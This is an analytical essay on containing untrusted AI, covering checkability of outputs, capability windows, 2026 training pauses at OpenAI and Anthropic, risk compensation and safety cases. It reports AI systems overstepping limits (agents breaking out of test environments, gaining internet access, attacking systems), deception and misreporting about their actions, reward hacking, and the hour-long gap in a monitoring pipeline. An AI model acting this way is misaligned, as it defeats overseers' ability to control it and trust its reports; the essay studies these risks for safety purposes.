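An untrusted AI's work is useful only if people can check it. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* objects that people can't check the outputs that would help most. *An AI-in-a-box success model* ranks a version of this problem as the worst danger in its own plan, ahead of persuasion and technical escape. A boxed AI might offer plans that look good but contain hidden flaws that benefit it, and arrange to avoid blame when they go wrong. If it would prefer that another AI, rather than its operators, rule the world, the author expects nothing good from any of its answers.

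The author replies that a myopic oracle has no reason to write a plan that looks good and fails. It acts only to get the reward, so the staff have to make a working answer the easiest way to get it. This is a good reply if they can run a decisive test first. They can test whether a share-trading program makes money, but the flaws in a method for keeping a superintelligence safe might show only when somebody used it on a superintelligence. If the staff reward the oracle for methods that seem convincing, it will optimize for sounding right, as BoMAI would.

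Checking must also take less effort than doing the work. If a piece of research takes ten days to do and one day to check, an oracle lets each researcher get through ten times as much. If checking takes nine days, each researcher gets through only 11% more.

Other AI systems might do some of the checking. Cold Takes mentions an experiment in which an AI trained to criticise its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately. But people still have to decide which criticisms are right. Karnofsky compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who asks one adult to watch for signs that another is lying, then has to judge the argument between them. He is unsure whether the child could find out the truth.

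The objection therefore rules out only some uses of a boxed AI. The AI could still find flaws in software, write programs that monitor other AI, or run experiments on small models that people can repeat. This work would help researchers work faster and might improve the next box. It is much harder to see how the staff could accept a complete solution to the problem of an AI's goals from an AI whose goals they don't trust.

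### Whether an AI can be useful and still fit the box

The argument works only if there is a range of capability in which an AI is good enough to do valuable research but not good enough to get past its restrictions, and that range may not exist.

The plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* depends on this range existing, at around the level of human experts. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Anthropic would set up about six largely independent ways of detecting bad aims, such as inspecting the model's inner workings and monitoring it after release. If one of them detected a problem, the developers would look for the cause, rewind the training to before the problem arose, and try again. They would then use the resulting model to automate much of the safety research needed for more capable ones. These methods mostly test an AI's aims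 rather than confine it, but they serve the same purpose as partial containment, since they need to work only until something better replaces them.

Each retry gives a misaligned model another chance to pass because the tests miss its flaws. Suppose the tests catch nine misaligned models in ten and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If nine attempts in ten do, the figure is about 47% (0.09 ÷ 0.19). A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of excellent tests might be able to retry thousands of times, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of retries could let a bad model through.

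The essay accepts that a model far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways round its tests that no human would have thought to look for. Some of the tests have already missed problems in less capable models. After its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour. Six good methods together might still catch an AI capable of a catastrophe, but a developer should now be less confident that its present methods would.

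Limited systems might also achieve more together than separately. Karnofsky suggests having one AI think slowly and carefully about each step, and training a faster one to imitate it. He expects limited AI to get people "pretty far" but eventually to lose out to AI without the limits. He also notes that such a team could be more dangerous than any of its members, so containment that worked for each of them might not work for the team.

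### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after AI agents accessed systems they were not supposed to. Staff gained this time by holding back the AI rather than by strengthening its containment, but the pauses still show what laboratories do with extra time.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its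 staff within 30 minutes. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Although this is quick for an organisation, an AI could have up to an hour after the system first detects a problem, which is a long time for a computer program.

On 31 August, Anthropic described how it had paused some of its AI training and testing. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. It stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. During the pauses, it built a program that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends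 the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, both sets of tests and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better version of the program.

Most of this work went into better containment, but an earlier pause at Anthropic dealt with training. In April the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them, including tasks that a model could win by cheating. To see what such faults do, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A developer who knows that cheating in training can have this effect can remove a cause of escape attempts, which will help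 even if containment is weak.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the company fixed these and barred internet access before it restarted. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on, so the repair also protected people outside the laboratory. METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had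 patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

Eleven days is less than a tenth of a four-month doubling, so the value of that pause depends almost entirely on the flaws OpenAI found and fixed. Anthropic's next delay is longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. He said no incident had prompted the delay. At the same doubling rate, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, so the delay gains as much time as improving a box to contain a model 27% more capable. UNN reports that Anthropic also moved more staff to safety and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

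A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of initial training and be spending the time on later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would probably expose it. The delay was still under way when Amodei announced it, and he said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That leaves the company to judge whether it has used the time well.

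## The case that containment breeds false confidence

A laboratory that judges its own progress on safety, as Anthropic plans to do in January, may overestimate it. Critics of containment work expect this to happen often, but "false confidence" covers several different complaints. People may believe that containment has solved the problem and stop working on it. They may know that it hasn't, but take bigger risks because they feel protected. Or containment may hold for so long that the AI is far more powerful by the time it escapes. This last problem could happen even to a laboratory that judged its safety accurately, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

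### Announcing the obvious answer

While arguing with Karnofsky about tool AI in 2012, Yudkowsky observed that many people thought the solution to AI safety was obvious but had different solutions in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with AI. Schmidhuber wanted an AI that valued a certain kind of complexity in what it observed. Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had all written that Yudkowsky's project was silly because the answer was plainly something else, but they disagreed about what. Vinge, Good and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had thought about intelligent machines for years without settling on tool AI.

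Yudkowsky was defending his institute against the charge of neglecting an obvious idea, and the list supports that defence. It doesn't show that tool AI is a bad idea, and one reader pointed out that most of these researchers hadn't found Yudkowsky's approach obvious either. But the list suggests that finding an answer obvious is poor evidence for it, because if five people are each certain that only their own approach could work, at least four are wrong.

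Such answers are also hard to refute while they are stated in ordinary language. Yudkowsky says that when he explained to would-be designers how their plans would go wrong, most replied that they had of course meant something else. He named Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, as a rare exception. Hutter had written his design as equations, so he could see for himself that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button. "Keep it in a box" is just as hard to refute until someone specifies the box and the machine. Christiano could find a fault in the early version of BoMAI because Cohen had written down exactly how it would work.

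Believing in an easy answer matters most when it changes what people work on. Yudkowsky took Karnofsky to mean that the institute's work was wasted if tool AI was the best strategy. He replied that a safe tool would need much the same research by much the same people. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it would still have been a mistake to stop that research because of a tool that existed only as a description.

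People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a measure because it isn't a complete answer. In an online discussion of boxing, one participant recalled that people worried about AI had mostly stopped talking about boxes after Yudkowsky won his early role-playing games. As a result, the participant said, nobody was pressing laboratories to contain their models, and OpenAI had experimented with giving one full access to the web. Another participant compared containment to a handicap in chess. The program Stockfish could beat him every time without its queen, but he could usually win if it played without its rooks as well. A third participant disputed the history, saying most people had agreed that a box wouldn't hold a steadily improving AI for long, but had never agreed that it wasn't worth using to gain a few months or years.

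OpenAI has since adopted one of the simplest partial measures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone. The attack supports both complaints, because OpenAI had not isolated its models enough and had trusted that isolation too much.

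### Taking more risks behind a barrier

People may act less cautiously because they have a safeguard, even when they know it is imperfect. This is called risk compensation. The best-known claim about it comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who evaluated federal safety standards for cars and concluded in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of how the idea is used in HIV prevention, says that later work proved his results wrong.

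Later research has had mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, reviews some of it. One study found that cyclists rode no faster with a helmet, while another found that men did but women didn't. A third found that motorcyclists tended to compensate for wearing a helmet by speeding. An analysis that pooled many studies found that helmets had reduced cyclists' injuries, with limited evidence of any harmful effect. Some riders may well compensate, but apparently not enough to make helmets useless.

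*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers wore an eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The researchers presented the helmet only as a way to hold the eye tracker, and the volunteers faced no danger that it could reduce. Those who wore the helmet still scored higher on tests of risk-taking. If the effect is real, an impressive box might make a laboratory careless about dangers that the box does nothing to prevent, such as a badly chosen reward, but one experiment with helmets is weak evidence for this.

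During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people feared that masks would give a false sense of security. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, a systematic review, describes the worry that wearers would wash their hands less and stand closer together. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer when the other person wore a mask, but that risk compensation was "at best partial". According to a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, people try to keep their perceived risk at a preferred level, so they would tend to offset any extra safety they noticed by taking more risks.

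The evidence for a large effect may be strongest in NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, according to *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Racing drivers can use extra safety to drive slightly faster, which makes them much more likely to win, whereas airline pilots gain little from flying recklessly. The essay concludes that compensation is usually partial, because researchers who measure the effect of making something safer usually find that it does some good.

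Nobody seems to have measured risk compensation in an AI laboratory. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which found that compensation occurs only in some settings, depending on how visible the safeguard is, how much people think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. All four factors suggest that a laboratory would be prone to it, because the staff built the box and have tested it, the company earns more from better models, and it decides what to train. But nearly all the research is about people who risk their own health or safety, whereas a company's decisions pass through committees and most of the people it endangers are outsiders.

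### When more safety work makes disaster more likely

*notes on risk compensation* also contains a simple model in which compensation more than cancels the benefit of safety work. Let S be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done. A laboratory then chooses a capability C, measured by how much the laboratory would gain if nothing went wrong. The chance that nothing goes wrong is e^(−C/S), so it falls as capability rises and improves with safety work. The laboratory chooses C to maximise

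e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The table uses k = 1 and compares a laboratory that can always gain from more capability with one that gains nothing beyond C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no upper limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
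|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without a limit, every increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the laboratory finds a larger gamble worth taking. It does so knowing the odds exactly, not out of false confidence. With a limit, safety work does harm at first and then good. The essay compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further work made each flight much safer.

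The formula is one of many possible choices, and the essay takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. A commenter pointed out that the effect occurs only if developers are holding back because of the danger. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't speed them up and is a pure gain. The author agreed that developers weren't holding back much at the time, but thought this could well change.

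OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In November OpenAI wrote that its new requirements slow down releases but "give us greater confidence to safely move forward". A company that slows down when it feels unsafe will presumably move faster as its confidence grows. That is reasonable if its safeguards have improved as much as its confidence, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether they have.

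Rivalry may drive risk-taking more than a feeling of protection does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. They often chose unsafe development even when personal risk was set to its highest level, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The experiment didn't test whether a safeguard makes people bolder, but it suggests that a laboratory without containment might take many of the same risks. *announcing the spt model web app for ai governance*, which introduces a set of theoretical models, adds that competition often makes risk compensation worse.

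Safeguards could also backfire by slowing the laboratories that adopt them. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that careful laboratories will voluntarily adopt new precautions and fall behind reckless ones. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post concedes that its claim that caution slows a laboratory is perhaps its weakest, and that customers and investors might prefer safer companies. It proposes regulation that binds every laboratory, so it gives no reason to abandon the precautions.

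### A longer fall

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) argues that safeguards could do more harm than good even if a laboratory's staff know the safeguards will fail one day and take no extra risks because of them.

The three philosophers compare AI to a rock climber who has barely left the ground and is bound to fall eventually. Chalk on her hands would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving her chalk would make her injuries worse.

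Their argument about AI has four premises. First, some serious failure is bound to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Third, safety measures increase that expected power, because they postpone the failure while AI continues to improve. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make matters worse. It follows that people shouldn't take safety measures. The philosophers suggest counting something as a failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't qualify.

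The reasoning is valid, and it requires only that later failures be worse on average. It doesn't apply to some precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, because clean scalpels don't gradually become more dangerous. But it applies to the argument for boxing an AI to buy time, which assumed that a late escape is no worse than an early one.

A safeguard can increase expected harm if it lets an AI grow more powerful before failing. Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI will certainly fail at its present power and do one unit of harm. With the safeguard, its power grows tenfold before it can fail. If harm is proportional to power, a failure would then do ten units. If q is the chance that the AI still fails, the expected harm is 10q, which is less than one unit only if q is below 10%. The safeguard must therefore prevent failure altogether more than 90% of the time to be worth having. If the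 AI's power grows by a factor of g, the safeguard must prevent failure more than 1 − 1/g of the time. If harm instead increases with the square of power, a tenfold increase in power requires a safeguard that works more than 99% of the time.

The figure is lower if harm has a ceiling, as the philosophers acknowledge. If the worst possible failure is only three times as bad as one today, the safeguard needs to work more than two-thirds of the time. If today's AI could already kill everyone, greater power couldn't make a failure any deadlier, and any safeguard that sometimes prevented one would be worth having. The calculation also ignores any good the AI does before it fails.

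### Ways to resist the argument

The philosophers call one reply to the argument Optimism. It denies that failure is certain. For this reply to succeed, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because making failures rarer only postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. The philosophers see several obstacles to this. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, a problem they call bottlenecking. They also expect safety to meet a "perfection barrier", because near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while causing damage requires none.

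People might use AI itself to improve the safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. The philosophers object that even if AI's power to protect keeps up with its power to harm on average, it will sometimes fall behind, which they call equilibrium fluctuation. Suppose the damage AI could do doubles every year, while the safeguards have a constant 1% chance of lapsing in any year. The expected damage in the eleventh year would be 1,024 times what it was in the first. To keep it constant, people would have to halve the chance of a lapse every year.

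These are good reasons to doubt that anything will stay safe forever, but they don't show that failure is certain. A bottleneck limits a single mechanism, and several mechanisms with different weaknesses can together be far more reliable than any one of them. Air travel became much safer even though pilots and engineers remained fallible. But aeroplanes don't look for weaknesses in their own safeguards, as a hostile AI could, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

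Someone who expects a failure could instead try to limit the damage, which the philosophers call Mitigation. They think it faces the same obstacles. Mitigation also depends on fallible people, and repairing damage, when it is possible at all, takes more precision than causing it. If AI's power to do damage keeps growing, even a brief lapse in mitigation could be disastrous.

They add that a measure can do harm by making it harder to predict when a failure will happen, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the potential damage starts at one unit and doubles every year. A failure after five years does 32 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after three years, doing 8 units, or after seven, doing 128, the average damage is 68 units.

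The philosophers accept that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, such as handles fixed to the rock that a climber can grab on the way down. Keeping a country's power-station controls offline is similar, because it limits what a failed AI can do without helping any AI become more powerful. The argument is therefore much weaker against containment around vulnerable targets than against a box that lets a laboratory keep scaling up its models.

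The philosophers use the heading "Holism" for replies based on more than the first failure. A serious failure might teach people how to prevent worse ones, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a final disaster. If that disaster is coming anyway, people could at least save lives in the meantime.

The philosophers answer that a safeguard that makes one climb end badly will do the same on the next, and that people may learn too slowly to keep up. They consider the bet on AI's benefits too speculative. They concede more about saving lives, agreeing that if three disasters are on the way and people can stop only the smallest, they should obviously stop it, even though the first disaster to happen will then be larger. But they add that nobody can be sure a final disaster is coming, and that AI that seems safe may attract investment that brings it closer. That last point relies on risk compensation,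 this time by investors.

Their answer about learning seems the weakest, because people can learn from failures that kill nobody. If a box has alarms, a partly successful escape attempt can teach the staff about both the box and the AI before a larger failure happens. OpenAI, for example, changed how it isolates and monitors its models after the attack on Hugging Face. But two months after that attack, another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions, so people don't always learn in time.

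### Stopping the climb

One reader of the paper objected that it overlooks halting development, which is what many safety advocates want most. The paper's argument doesn't apply to a halt, because a halt doesn't make AI more powerful when the first failure comes. The philosophers have little reason to disagree, since they list a ban on some AI research among the policies their conclusion might support. The argument does apply to a temporary pause if a laboratory uses it to build stronger containment and then resumes development, as happened in most of the pauses of 2026.

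Another reader, who had proposed some alignment methods, agreed that the argument applied to them, but replied that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. This points to a hidden assumption in the climbing analogy. A failure might not end the development of AI the way a fall ends a climb.

Suppose an AI without a safeguard fails now and does one unit of harm. Developers carry on, and a later AI with ten times the power does ten more, for a total of eleven. A safeguard that only postponed the first failure until AI was ten times as powerful would reduce the total to ten. But if the early failure has a chance h of persuading people to stop for good, the expected total without the safeguard is 1 + 10(1 − h), which is less than the ten units with it whenever h is above 10%.

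The dispute therefore depends largely on how people would react to an early disaster. If thousands had died, a 10% chance that developers would stop doesn't seem too much to expect, so their recklessness doesn't defeat the argument by itself. So far, laboratories have responded to incidents by pausing for days or weeks, but those incidents did far less harm. Withholding a safeguard in the hope that a disaster will teach people a lesson also seems grim. Anyone who could persuade developers to stop after a disaster should at least try to do so beforehand.

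Whether powerful AI is certain to fail depends partly on whether people can give it good aims. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend related doubts about this in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, including the claim that AI will form goals that conflict with people's. They were answering a critic who thought their objections gave no good reason to lose much confidence in alignment. If the critic is right, powerful AI may never fail catastrophically, as the argument assumes it will.

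### What it would take to say "solved"

A laboratory is less likely to announce a solution too early if it has said beforehand what would count as one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes defining a solution by two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, whether or not people use them.

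People fail if they lose Safety. To solve the problem, they must achieve both goals while building superintelligent agents and learning to use the agents' main abilities safely. Carlsmith also describes two other outcomes. People avoid the problem if they don't build such agents, which is the present situation. They handle it if they build the agents but can use them safely only for certain tasks or under severe restrictions.

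By this standard, even a perfect box would not usually solve the problem. Suppose a laboratory seals a superintelligence in a vault and safely gets mathematical proofs out of it. Carlsmith would say the laboratory has "handled" the problem. If people still got the main benefits of superintelligence some other way, such as from narrower AI, he would count that as a "victory" too. A laboratory that distinguishes these terms can be proud of its box without overstating what it achieves.

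Carlsmith's standard for "solved" is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't require that people could safely build still more powerful AI, or that careful developers could keep pace with reckless ones. One laboratory could meet it when a rival's rogue AI was about to take over. Carlsmith says so, but someone who reads only the announcement that the problem is solved would probably expect to be safe.

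Carlsmith prefers the weaker standard because he thinks people shouldn't try to settle the whole future in advance. If they can get safe help from one superintelligence, it can help them with whatever comes next. This partly answers the claim that failure is certain, because the safeguard in his plan only has to last until that help is available and sufficient. The plan would still fail if the rogue AI defeated the safeguard before then.

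### Writing the argument down

Laboratories have to decide whether to continue a training run long before they could meet Carlsmith's standard. In many dangerous industries, people justify such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A good safety case covers a particular system and use, so it is much narrower than a claim to have solved AI safety.

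OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It admitted that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases.

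A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished model, because training changes the system being assessed. A laboratory might show that its box holds today's model, but the run is supposed to produce a more capable one. The case would need to specify how much more capable the model may become before the argument stops applying, and who will stop the run at that point.

Safety cases can curb false confidence by making people state their assumptions. "The model is in a secure sandbox" becomes a series of claims about the network, the monitoring and the people who answer alarms, and a critic can test each one. Writing a safety case can also reveal how uncertain its conclusion is. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

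The same document can also give false confidence. A long list of tests looks reassuring even if the model has learned to pass them without being safe, or if one hidden fault undermines them all. Staff may feel they have dealt with a danger once they have written a section about it. The people who write the document usually want to continue the run, so they have a reason to look harder for evidence that supports continuing.

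There is some evidence that OpenAI will act on unwelcome test results. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wasn't sure that OpenAI's proposed safety cases would be enough, but thought they would be a great improvement if fully carried out. He also noted that the previous model was less than a month old, so OpenAI could easily skip a release. Stopping a run that OpenAI badly needed would be a harder test of its willingness to act on such results.

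OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This gives people who didn't write the safety case a chance to object, but they still belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. An outside reviewer with the power to stop a run would be a stronger check. OpenAI could also publish how often reviewers reject a safety case and what happens afterwards. If they never reject one, the company is probably using the cases more to express its confidence than to test it.
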